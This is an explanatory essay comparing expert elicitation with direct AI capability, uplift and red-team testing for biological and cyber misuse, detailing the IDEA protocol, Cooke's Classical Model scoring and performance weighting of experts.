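# How reliable is expert elicitation as a substitute for direct AI capability testing?

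## What expert estimates and direct tests each measure

Expert elicitation is a way to get numerical estimates from specialists when data are scarce. An organiser follows a fixed procedure to ask several experts precisely worded questions, and each expert gives a figure and says how uncertain they are about it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the method to estimate the risks of power plants. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI systems, especially to estimate how much a system could help someone cause serious harm, for instance through a biological attack or a cyberattack.

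The other way to learn about misuse potential is to test the system directly. Evaluators run it, alone or with human users, on a set of tasks and measure the result. Some direct tests are quick. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, got access to OpenAI's new flagship model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Laboratory tests with people can take much longer. The trial of novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that by late 2026 newer models were already giving better advice than the ones the trial's participants had used. Some tests are also hazardous. Smith, Rose and colleagues point out in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations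 for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)* that building a test around a dangerous task may spread knowledge of how to do it.

Experts, by contrast, can answer within a month. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study that collected estimates from seven cybersecurity experts in a two-hour online workshop. That is fast for elicitation, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls costly and time-consuming too. A developer or regulator with a new system may be able to ask experts instead of testing it, depending on what they want to know.

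### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability is what the system can do, and a typical measure of it is the Virology Capabilities Test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the test as 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about the know-how that laboratory work demands. In SecureBio's testing, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, against a baseline of 21.6% for human experts. The score leaves out questions that the model refused, so it measures what the system can do when it answers. A member of the public using the system with its safeguards on might get much less from it.

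Uplift is how much the system improves a person's performance compared with what they could do using other resources, usually an internet search. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers a hypothetical controlled experiment showing that AI access raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. Righetti models this as an increase from about 1% to about 11%.

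Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people who use the system and H is the performance of people who do without it. A ratio of 1 means the system gives no help. For Righetti's graduates the ratio is 11. If nobody could do the task unaided, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability. The ratio is useful for comparing different tasks, but it doesn't show how many people are in the group. Righetti's model also has a less qualified group that is ten times as large as the graduate group, and its success rate rises from about 0.1% to about 1%. That gain of less than one percentage point adds nearly as many capable people as the gain among the graduates.

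A highly capable model doesn't necessarily give its users high uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but the models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so the novices missed much of what the models could do. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that untrained people in a laboratory often lack skill rather than knowledge, so the gap may be even wider there.

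Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. To get from uplift to risk, Righetti has to account for factors that have little to do with AI: how many people would attempt such an attack in a given year, how many of them the authorities would stop, whether an outbreak would take hold, and how many people would die. Righetti considers a case in which the 10-point gain occurs, AI systems also help produce attack plans that an expert panel would judge satisfactory, and there are no new safeguards. In that case, Righetti estimates that the chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. Averaged over all years, including those without an epidemic, deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

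In the model, the number of people who could engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly risk rises only about sevenfold. One reason is that Righetti assumes people with a doctorate in laboratory biology are several times more likely to try than the newly capable people, few of whom have one. No test of an AI system provides evidence for or against this assumption about motive.

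Jackson and colleagues accordingly call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks. In practice, however, AI developers commonly use capability as a proxy for risk, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, because capability is what they can measure.

### How to read an estimate

Righetti's 1.0% a year is a probability estimate, a number for how likely someone thinks an event is. It is not a measured frequency, and one year without the event would not refute it. With enough estimates, one can check whether an expert is well calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred of the events they give a 1% chance happen.

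When several experts answer, organisers often report the median, which is the middle answer when all are sorted from lowest to highest. If five experts say 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.3%, but the average is above 4% because of one person's answer. The median is therefore robust against a slip or a misread question, but it also gives the fifth expert, who might know something the others don't, no more influence than if they had said 2%.

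A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, usually with a 5% chance that the value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a common way to obtain one.

Under the procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

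Righetti's interval around the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, a nearly ninetyfold range. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.6%, with an interval from 0.1% to 3.3%.

An interval around a measurement expresses a different kind of uncertainty from a range around an expert estimate, even though the two look the same. Zhang, Knight and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 around their result of 4.16. That interval reflects chance variation in a limited sample, and a larger study would normally narrow it. A hundred more reviewers would not necessarily narrow Righetti's range, because much of it comes from things nobody knows.

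### What each method can reach

Zhang observes that evaluators of biological and cyber misuse rely on the same three kinds of direct test. The cheapest is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, open questions or long assignments that the system carries out by itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses that benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow comparison between models. Benchmarks measure capability. Jackson and colleagues consider a good score evidence that a capability exists, but poor evidence of how likely anyone is to use it or with what consequences.

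In red teaming, people probe a system for harmful capabilities or behaviour and adapt their approach to its responses. Much of this work concerns safeguards. Under the scheme in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers use capability tests to check whether a system needs safeguards, and red teaming to check whether the safeguards suffice. Red teaming provides little evidence about uplift, though. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that the exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search.

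An uplift trial supplies that baseline by randomly giving some participants access to the AI system and comparing their results with those of the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a condition in which the system does the task alone, because otherwise a participant who merely copies the model's answer looks like a successful collaborator. Even a well-run trial measures uplift on a safe substitute task, because it would be unethical to have volunteers make a weapon. For instance, Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience try to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. How far success at such a task carries over to a dangerous one is a matter of judgement.

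None of these tests produces a figure for risk. An expert panel can give figures for risk, capability and uplift, but each figure records what the experts believe. Their willingness to give a number doesn't show that they are in a position to know it.

### Four jobs for an expert estimate

Take the virology test again. An organiser could put any of these questions to a panel:

- What would this system score on the test today?
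- When will an AI system match the best team of virologists on it?
- If a system does match them, how likely is a human-caused epidemic?
- How likely is such an epidemic in a given year as things stand?

An organiser who asks experts about today's score wants to use their estimates in place of a measurement of present capability. Smith and colleagues propose something similar for specialised biological tools. They would assess the tools from the literature and expert advice before deciding whether to test them.

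Answering the question about the best team means predicting a test result. The question comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most of them expected the result after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio tested for it, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already achieved it by April 2025.

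Errors in the answers to the other questions are harder to catch. The median expert in the survey put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. The 1.5% figure is the experts' interpretation of a test result. Murray and colleagues similarly asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware, given the hardest benchmark task that its AI system could solve. Estimates like these cannot replace the test, because the experts are interpreting its result. The 0.3% figure estimates a risk that no test of an AI system can measure. The only full check would be to wait for the epidemics that the estimate is meant to help prevent.

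An expert estimate is strictly a substitute for a test only when it estimates what the test would measure, either the score a system gets now or the result of a later test. Researchers can then check the estimate directly by running the test.

The boundary between what experts must estimate and what tests can measure can shift. An organiser might ask experts what share of novices with access to the system would succeed at a stand-in task, rather than what a benchmark score implies for the chance of an attack. An uplift trial could then check their prediction. Murray and colleagues expect risk models to depend less on elicitation as tests become more realistic. But tests will still be unable to measure some parts of the problem, such as how many people want to start an epidemic.

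Expert elicitation also depends on testing. Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data from tests or real incidents. If a regulator stopped testing and relied on a panel, the panel would eventually have little evidence to work from. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not let them substitute expert interviews for testing. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must run tests such as benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies while also gathering information from sources such as the scientific literature and expert interviews.

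## How experts are questioned and scored

Expert elicitation follows a fixed procedure because experts, like everyone else, make predictable errors. They stay too close to the first number they see (anchoring), and they are overconfident, so their ranges are too narrow. They read the same question in different ways, and in meetings they tend to defer to whoever has the highest standing. A careful organiser takes steps against each error and may also test the experts on questions with known answers to learn whose estimates to trust.

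### From Delphi to IDEA

One way to get a number from a group is to have its members talk until they agree. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, say that discussion lets people share knowledge and correct misunderstandings. But they warn that groups striving for agreement are prone to overconfidence and groupthink, and that outsiders can't verify or reproduce the result.

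In the Delphi method, experts each answer a questionnaire alone instead of meeting. A facilitator shows everyone the others' answers without names, and the experts answer again, usually for a few rounds. The anonymity means a junior researcher can disagree with a famous professor without knowing whose answer it is. The method originally aimed for consensus, but many organisers no longer require it.

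Delphi has a mixed record, according to Hanea and colleagues. Answers may converge over the rounds without becoming more accurate. Experts seem to improve more when they see each other's reasons as well as their estimates, but even then they can't easily ask what someone meant. One Delphi exercise on plant health had considerable delays, possibly because the experts couldn't talk to each other or to the facilitator.

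The IDEA protocol brings discussion back, but places it between two private estimates. It grew out of the Australian government's requests for better biosecurity advice, and researchers have since used it for panels on AI risk. The letters stand for four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the questions and gives a private first estimate.
2. Discuss: the experts see everyone's estimates and talk about the differences.
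3. Estimate: each expert gives a second estimate, again in private.
4. Aggregate: an analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

The experts do not have to agree at any point. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues report in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that, in their experience, a panel needs two to six weeks to answer 20 to 30 questions, and the organisers need two weeks to four months to prepare.

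### Choosing experts and writing questions

The guide recommends 10 to 20 experts, although groups gain little accuracy beyond 6 to 12. Experts mainly need to understand the questions. Beyond that, Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to seek variety in age, gender, background and specialism rather than eminence. People with different backgrounds are more likely to make different mistakes, which can cancel out when the analyst combines their answers.

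Vague questions are a major source of error. If an organiser wants to know how much a new AI system helps novices in a laboratory and asks "Would it help a lot?", each expert may interpret the question differently. It would be better to ask, "Of 100 novices with access to this system, how many will complete the task within eight weeks?" The organiser would also have to state who counts as a novice, what counts as completing the task and whether the system's safeguards are on. Asking for a count out of 100 leaves less room for misunderstanding than asking for a probability.

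Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, suggest a thought experiment in which experts predict the result of a measurement that is possible in principle but not in practice. This works well for misuse potential, because a dangerous uplift trial is such a measurement.

Questions can be ambiguous even after careful review. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous. This apparently caused large differences between the answers, and the facilitator had to clarify both questions before the discussion.

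Organisers also have to decide what experts should read beforehand. Past data can make a question clearer, but experts may anchor on it, and then the whole panel may be wrong in the same direction. The guide recommends withholding background material until after the first estimate, so that experts start from their own reasoning and sources. For the same reason, experts can consult anyone except each other before the discussion.

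### Asking for a range before a best guess

IDEA's standard format has four parts. For the question about novices, they would be:

- Realistically, what is the lowest the number could be?
- Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest values?

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes this format. The order matters because an expert who starts with a best guess tends to anchor on it and add a little on each side, while starting with the extremes makes them think about what could push the number down or up. Asking for the two ends separately also helps. As Hu and Simmons (2023) recount, Soll and Klayman found in 2004 that people were slightly less overconfident when they gave a lower and an upper bound separately than when they gave a single range.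 Soll and Klayman's explanation was that people have to search their knowledge twice and so find more varied evidence. The word "realistically" discourages safe but useless answers, such as 0 and 100.

With the last part, experts can choose a range they are comfortable with and say how sure they are of it. The analyst then converts all the ranges to the same confidence level. Say an expert answers 10, 40 and 20, with 60% confidence. For a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower end moves from 10 to 5 and the upper end from 40 to 50. In symbols, with L, U and B for the lowest value, highest value and best guess, C for the expert's confidence and S for the desired level:

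lower end = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper end = B + (U − B) × S/C

This rough rule sometimes gives impossible results, such as a negative number of people, which the analyst cuts off. Experts see the adjusted range after the first round and can correct it in the second.

Some evidence supports the four-part format. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested it in three studies with 21, 24 and 34 specialists in public health or ecology. The experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, so they were still overconfident by about 12 percentage points, which Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call a substantial improvement on earlier studies. In a direct comparison, the format reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations relative to one without the confidence question. But the uncertainty interval ran from 0.04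 to 1.18, so the true benefit could range from almost nothing to very large.

For a one-off event, such as a human-caused epidemic next year, experts give only a lowest, highest and best probability. The organiser drops the confidence question because many experts find it confusing to say how confident they are in a probability. Hanea and colleagues say the main purpose of asking for the lowest and highest is to make experts think harder about their best estimate. The range is hard to check, because whether or not the epidemic happens, the outcome doesn't reveal a true probability to compare it with.

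### What discussion adds

After the first round, the experts receive a graph of everyone's estimates, labelled with code names. The facilitator picks out answers that differ widely and asks what could make the true value so high or so low, to find out whether people have read the question differently or know different things. The second round is private, so experts can change their estimates without losing face or keep them without pressure.

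In the Great Barrier Reef study, a single misunderstanding skewed one group's average estimate. The group was asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish the monitoring team would count per two-minute survey. All but one member answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates, including the person who gave the high answer, and the average fell to 0.32. The monitoring team later measured 0.14.

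*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) covers six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The experts answered between five and ten factual questions, saw and discussed each other's answers, and then answered again. Average accuracy improved in every workshop. Second-round estimates were also better in the reef study, for both individuals and groups.

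Hanea and colleagues studied forecasts of world events from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 people answered questions in IDEA groups, such as whether Turkey would release an imprisoned Kurdish leader by a certain date. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is twice the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, and the worst possible score is 2. Most participants who changed their forecasts after discussion improved their average scores.

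These results don't prove that discussion caused the improvement. The tournament had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, so participants may have improved just by thinking about the question again. In two of Burgman and colleagues' workshops, half the participants saw the others' estimates but didn't discuss them. Excluding them made no important difference to the results, so the workshops don't show how much of the gain came from discussion.

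Indirect evidence suggests that discussion itself improves forecasts. In the tournament, people who posted more comments and shared more material had better Brier scores. But this might be because conscientious forecasters both comment more and forecast better.

Discussion also made the tournament participants more confident and narrowed their ranges. Hanea and colleagues found no reliable link between participants' confidence and their accuracy, so an organiser should not take a panel's growing confidence as a sign that it has become more accurate.

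### Testing the experts

Organisers normally ask experts for estimates because nobody knows the answers, which makes it hard to tell good experts from bad ones. The mathematician Roger Cooke's Classical Model addresses this by adding calibration questions, usually 10 to 15, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know.

A panel on food poisoning, for example, had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Experts should be able to give ranges that are narrow enough to be useful and usually contain the true figure, though nobody expects them to know it exactly.

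Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, say the best calibration questions ask for predictions in the experts' own field that the organisers can check soon afterwards. Unpublished past results from the same field and predictions from a neighbouring field are also reasonable. Past results from a neighbouring field are a last resort. Organisers sometimes have to ask about something outside the field because it has no data. For example, when a parasite appeared in a new species of oyster, the organisers asked about other combinations of parasites and oysters.

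For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second, and a 95% chance of being below the third. Analysts can also get these numbers from the four-part format by converting the range to 90% confidence, using its ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles, and treating the best guess as the 50th.

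The percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5th, between the 5th and 50th, between the 50th and 95th, and above the 95th. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bins in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst compares these with s, the shares of true answers that actually fell into each bin. With N questions, the size of the mismatch is

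2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the results for the four bins. The sum is zero if s and p are identical and grows as they move apart. Multiplying by 2N reflects the fact that a given mismatch is stronger evidence when it persists over more questions.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will show some mismatch by chance. The amount approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. There are three because any three of the four shares determine the fourth. The calibration score is the probability, under this distribution, that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least as much mismatch as the expert being scored.

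For example, an expert might answer 10 questions whose true answers fall into the four bins 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. Each outer bin adds 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), or 0.538, and each inner bin adds 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or −0.162. The total is 0.751, and multiplying it by 20 gives about 15.0. A chi-square variable exceeds 15.0 only about 0.2% of the time, so the expert's score is 0.002. The score is low because the expert was overconfident, with 90% ranges that missed six of the 10 answers when they should have missed about one.

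An expert with counts of 1, 4, 5 and 0 scores far higher. Their total is 0.075, the mismatch is 1.5 and the score is 0.68. The table adds three experts whose results show less obvious properties of the score.

| True answers in each bin | Answers inside the 90% range | Mismatch | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 1, 4, 5, 0 | 9 of 10 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
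| 1, 9, 0, 0 | 9 of 10 | 13.9 | 0.003 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 of 10 | 2.1 | 0.55 |

Analysts often call an expert statistically accurate if their score is above 0.05. The expert with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 meets this threshold, even though their 90% ranges contained the truth only six times in 10. Cooke (2022) acknowledges in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that ten questions are too few to catch anything but gross errors. He defends the number as a compromise that doesn't overburden the experts, and adds that differences between experts are usually large enough to show up anyway. He also cautions that the score measures how well the data fit the expert's statements and is not a pass-or-fail test.

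Counts of 1, 9, 0 and 0 produce a very low score because all the true answers count as below the expert's 50th percentile. This usually means the expert consistently guesses too high. But *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) points out that an expert whose best guess was exactly right nine times out of 10 could get the same counts and fail. This is because, by convention, a true answer equal to the 50th percentile counts as below it. Such a case is unlikely, but it shows that the score measures how accurately experts describe their uncertainty, not how close their best guesses are.

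The expert in the last row might simply have given enormous ranges. To identify such experts, the Classical Model has an information score, which is higher the more an expert narrows down the possibilities. For each question, the analyst first takes the smallest range that includes every expert's percentiles and, if known, the true answer, and widens it slightly. Someone who knew nothing would treat all values in this background range as equally likely. The information score measures how far the expert's distribution departs from that:

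Σ p ln(p/r)

Here r is the share of the background range that each of the expert's four bins takes up. The expert's score is the average over all the questions.

In the example of the 100 novices, suppose the background range runs from 0 to 100. An expert who gives 10, 20 and 40 for the three percentiles has bins that take up 10%, 10%, 20% and 60% of the range, which gives an information score of 0.88. Another expert gives 15, 20 and 30. Their 90% range is half as wide, and they score 1.48. The true answer affects the score only by helping to set the background range, so an expert can score high with a narrow range that misses the true answer. Because the background range also depends on what the other experts say, comparing information scores between panels makes little sense.

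The Classical Model multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score, and organisers can use the product to give higher-scoring experts more influence. The product depends mostly on calibration because, according to Cooke, information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. An expert therefore can't make up for poor calibration by giving very narrow ranges.

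Misuse questions can be difficult for this method because the quantities are often tiny. Hanea and Nane note that experts who estimate a very small percentage may put their 5th percentile at 0%, which strictly implies a 5% chance that the percentage is below zero. Analysts usually add a tiny amount to avoid this. Where experts think in powers of ten, Cooke recommends measuring the background range on a logarithmic scale, so that the step from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%.

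### How well experts score

Most individual experts fail the Classical Model's test of statistical accuracy. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the model between 2006 and 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Cooke and colleagues later extended the data to 49 studies with 530 experts, about three quarters of whom scored below the 0.05 threshold. Only about 5% of perfectly calibrated experts would fail. Because the test catches only gross errors, some of the experts who passed were probably not well calibrated either.

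The 58 people who completed both rounds of the reef study did slightly better than the experts in Cooke's panels. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues scored them on 13 questions, and 23 of the 58 were statistically accurate. They had used the four-part format and discussed their answers, but this doesn't show that IDEA improves calibration, because the questions and participants were also different. The best participant scored 0.53 out of a possible 0.93, and the whole gap came from one extra answer falling outside their ranges. With so few questions, small differences in score are not a sound basis for ranking experts.

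### Can an organiser tell who is good?

If the best experts were easy to recognise, an organiser could just invite them. Burgman and colleagues tested this in their six workshops. After short introductions, participants rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do, from 0 to 10. People's ratings of themselves closely matched the ratings they got from others, with a correlation of 0.85 across the workshops, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People with more years of experience also got higher ratings.

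The ratings did not reliably predict who would do well. In the second round, their correlations with participants' errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12, where a negative correlation means that higher-status participants tended to be closer to the truth. None was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues fairly conclude that status is a poor guide to performance, but their data don't show that it is worthless. Each workshop had at most 25 participants, and the correlation was at least slightly negative in five of the six. These results fit a weak advantage for highly regarded experts as well as they fit no advantage.

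However, other studies had similar results. In the reef study, professional background and demographic details didn't predict who would do best. In Pursuit's *Harnessing the power of experts*, Mark Burgman says all five research groups in the US intelligence tournament found that experience, publications and status were no guide to how well a person could predict. The only useful guide was the person's past performance on similar questions.

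That assumes that skill lasts. An expert might score well on 10 questions through luck and do no better than anyone else on the next 10. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested for this by scrambling panels. If 15 experts have each answered 10 questions, for example, a computer deals their answers out to 15 artificial experts, each of whom gets one person's answer to question one, another's answer to question two, and so on. The artificial panel should show much the same pattern of scores if differences between the real experts are just luck, but a different pattern if some people are consistently good and others consistently bad, because scrambling mixes their answers together.

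The researchers scrambled each of their 49 panels 1,000 times. By luck alone, the real panel's average calibration score would be expected to rank in the top 5% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the studies. It did so in 20, and the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a trillion. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in only about a fifth of the panels.

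This is strong evidence that experts differ in a stable way within a panel, but it doesn't show what the difference is. Some people may know more, while others may just habitually give wider ranges. In the reef study, statistically accurate participants did tend to have lower information scores. The test also covers only questions answered within the same panel, so it can't show whether the experts who did well would still do well a year later or on another subject.

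There is less evidence over longer periods. From the third year of the intelligence tournament, Hanea and colleagues put the previous year's best forecasters together in groups, without telling them. These groups did better than the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

There is even less reason to expect skill to carry over to a different type of question. Hanea and Nane mention two studies in which experts who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating the dependence between quantities, and vice versa. Doing well on calibration questions about benchmark scores therefore doesn't show that an expert can estimate how a higher score would change the chance of an attack.

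### Feedback and AI misuse

Some professions produce people with good judgement. Burgman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, whose predictions improve with experience. A forecaster makes a definite prediction under their own name and finds out within days whether it was right. They can compare hundreds of forecasts with the weather that followed and adjust. Long experience may not help much when feedback is weak or the situation is new.

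Political commentators show what happens without such feedback. According to Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the better known and more often quoted political experts are, the less reliable their predictions tend to be. They are paid for their opinions but rarely have to answer for their mistakes. If a prediction fails, they can say it was almost right or wrong only about the timing.

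Experts on AI misuse face both kinds of situation, depending on the question. Someone who predicts a system's score on the Virology Capabilities Test can learn the answer quickly. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three weeks. Experts who made such predictions regularly could in principle learn from them much as weather forecasters do. Feedback on uplift is slower, because each trial can take months. The systems also change in the meantime, so what experts learn from one trial may no longer hold for the next models they judge.

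Still, predicting an uplift trial's result resembles a task that structured groups have done well. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA has helped people accurately predict which research findings would replicate. In both cases, experts study a description of an experiment and estimate its result.

Experts who estimate the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic get almost no feedback. If one says 0.3% a year and another says 1.5%, both will most likely see no such epidemic for decades, and neither will learn who was closer. Experts on cyberattacks have more to learn from because attacks are much more common, but victims often can't tell whether an attack would have succeeded without AI, and they never hear of the people who tried and gave up. Discussion lets experts share evidence and correct each other's misreadings, but it can't tell them about outcomes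 that none of them has seen.

The same gap limits the calibration questions an organiser can write. Unpublished trial results would be close to ideal for a panel on uplift. But if the panel is estimating how many people would attempt an attack, or how often the authorities would stop them, the organiser may have to use past cases from related subjects, such as conventional terrorism. Hanea and Nane would regard using such cases as a last resort.

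## How separate estimates are combined

To combine the experts' final estimates into one, an analyst must decide how much weight to give each expert and what kind of average to take. Both decisions can change the result a lot. For example, if four experts put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, their mean is 2.85% but their median is 0.65%.

### Weighting experts by their scores

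Under equal weighting, every expert has the same influence. The organiser needs no calibration questions and doesn't have to tell an eminent professor that their answers count for less. The Classical Model's alternative is performance weighting, which uses the product of an expert's calibration and information scores as their weight but ignores anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff:

w = C × I if C ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

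where C is the calibration score, I is the information score and α is the cutoff. The analyst divides each weight by the total so that they add up to 1.

For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Carl have calibration scores of 0.68, 0.10 and 0.002, and information scores of 0.9, 1.5 and 1.8. Multiplying each person's two scores gives 0.612, 0.15 and 0.0036. With a calibration cutoff of 0.05, Ana gets about 80% of the weight, Ben gets about 20% and Carl gets none. Carl would have had only about 0.5% without the cutoff, so a low cutoff hardly matters here. A cutoff of 0.5 would give Ana all the weight.

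Cooke describes three ways to set the cutoff. The analyst can use a conventional threshold such as 0.05, choose one so low that everybody counts, or try every possible cutoff and keep the one that gives the panel as a whole the best score on the calibration questions. Optimising the cutoff in this last way typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits the idea to Simon French and notes that some practitioners prefer to keep everyone in. This has worked well in practice, although it doesn't quite fit the theory behind the model, in which the cutoff ensures that experts can get the best long-run score only by stating what they really believe.

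Cooke rejects searching for the weights that give the panel the best score, because those weights generally don't reflect how well each expert did. Experts might also slant their answers to influence the result.

### Testing the weights on new questions

Performance weighting nearly always scores better than equal weighting on the questions used to set the weights. Cooke found that it had a higher combined score (calibration times information) in 53 of 58 panels from 2006 to 2021. But this test uses the same answers to set the weights and to evaluate them, so it doesn't show whether the weights also help with new questions, which is what an organiser needs to know. The answers to the panel's real questions are rarely known in time to check this.

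Researchers therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, recommend using 80% of the questions to set the weights, because with fewer the weights vary widely depending on which questions are chosen, and with more too few questions remain for the test.

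If a panel has answered 10 calibration questions, there are 45 ways to pick eight of them. For each selection, the computer works out the experts' weights from those eight questions and scores performance weighting and equal weighting on the other two. It averages each method's combined score over all 45 selections and divides the performance-weighting average by the equal-weighting average. A ratio above 1 means that performance weighting scored higher on average.

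Cooke and colleagues made this comparison for 49 panels, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weighting did better in 42 of them. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of it doing better in that many panels would be less than one in five million. The geometric mean of the ratios was 1.63. With this kind of average, a ratio of 4 in one panel and 1/4 in another would cancel out to 1.

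The gain from performance weighting came from narrower distributions. Its average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting; a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss relative to the extra informativeness. They note that doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range.

But a handful of test questions can't measure calibration well. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, considers a severely overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. This expert has a 24% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one on five questions, and a 14% chance on ten. The cross-validation tests often used even fewer questions. A regulator who worries mainly about an unexpected extreme outcome might reasonably prefer the wider ranges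 that equal weighting produces.

How much a panel gains depends mostly on its best expert. In Cooke and colleagues' data, the average ratio was 2.1 in panels whose best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, and 1.2 in the others. It was 2.0 when performance weighting gave all the weight to the best expert, and 1.4 when it didn't. The number of experts and the number of calibration questions mattered less.

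Performance weighting can only shift influence towards people who are already on the panel. If one of them gives narrow and accurate ranges, equal weighting dilutes their answers with everyone else's. If nobody does well, performance weighting has little to offer. Organisers can't reliably identify the best expert by reputation, so they still have to invite several people and test them.

Which expert appears best can also depend on which questions the organiser asks. One panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, which allows 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these selections, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the selection. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not a particular set of weights.

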